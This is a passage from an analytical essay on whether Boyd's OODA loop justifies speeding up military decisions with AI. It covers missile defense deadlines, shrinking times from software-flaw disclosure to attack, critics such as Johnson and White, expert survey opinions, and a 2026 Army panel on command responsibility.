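The missile's flight time gives the ship 25 seconds to respond, even if the attacker spent a week planning. The ship does not have to confuse the attacker or complete more decision cycles than he does. Missile defense is therefore an excellent reason to automate some decisions, but it provides no evidence for Boyd's claim that a faster tempo makes the enemy collapse.

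Computer security has a similar deadline. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. A defender who takes a week to install a fix is now often too late. The Cipher Brief limits its argument to cases like this, and accepts that people add real value to most military decisions. Extending the argument to campaign planning would require evidence that planners face a deadline they cannot meet.

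### Critics of the simple loop

Some critics of automation, such as James Johnson in a 2022 article on automating the OODA loop, start from Boyd's own emphasis on orientation. Johnson argued that AI could not effectively, reliably or safely help people understand the strategic environment, let alone replace them. AI has changed enormously since 2022, so his claim about what it can do is weak evidence today without new tests.

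Johnson's use of orientation holds up better. He treats perception, emotion and mental shortcuts as part of how commanders make sense of an unpredictable world. If he is right, a commander who hands orientation to an AI saves time but also gives up some control over how his side understands the war. The commander might reasonably accept that loss for missile defense and refuse it for a decision to widen the war, however capable the AI is.

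White thinks automation is replacing Boyd's loop with what he calls "predict-act". First, AI merges observation and orientation into instant recognition. Then it begins to predict what the enemy will do. Finally, it acts without human approval once its confidence passes a set level. Such a force wins by acting before the enemy does, rather than by going through Boyd's cycle faster. White worries most that such a system can predict what will happen without anyone understanding why.

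In a comment below the article, one reader objected that White had started from the simple four-step loop. In Boyd's 1995 diagram, orientation shapes every other stage, so the reader argued that an AI-made picture of the battlefield only improves observation and may bypass orientation altogether. The dispute affects the choice of remedies. White's include thresholds set in advance, teams that try to fool their own side's AI, and random exercises in which staff reconstruct the AI's reasoning. The reader also wants short pauses during operations, in which officers ask what single fact would most change their assessment.

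People who work on these systems also disagree about the loop. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) includes a survey that asked military experts whether the loop was a good metaphor for a planned American network linking sensors and weapons across all the services. One said yes, because the aim was to "react inside the enemy's decision space". Another thought it was potentially useful, but only at the tactical level. A third said many people used it as a "crutch", which Boyd had not intended. These are opinions rather than results, but they make it hard to treat the loop as a settled theory of what AI should speed up.

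*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* accepts that the faster side wins if all else is equal, but it criticizes the loop for leaving out planning, delays in the system and the question of when to stop. These omissions make speed look like the whole aim. The paper instead builds on Brehmer's version of the loop, which includes the delays. In the missile launcher example, such a model would show the commander that the search took 40 minutes and his own approval only two.

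Supporters of speed usually answer that the enemy will not wait. Summaries of their position often combine two different advantages, deciding first and deciding better. The American Security Project, a research organization in Washington, writes that whoever uses technology "to reach the best decisions first, wins". But one side may decide first while the other decides better, and the slogan can't be used to predict which is more likely to win.

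DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026) reports an expectation at an Army conference that decision speed will heavily dictate future conflicts. On the same panel, Major General John Cogbill said that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility". His point holds even for an AI that never makes a mistake, because someone still has to answer for the decision to kill. An enemy who does not care about that responsibility may gain some time by leaving people out of the decision. The value of that time will depend on the weapon and target, and the Sabre's kill ratio does not help estimate it.
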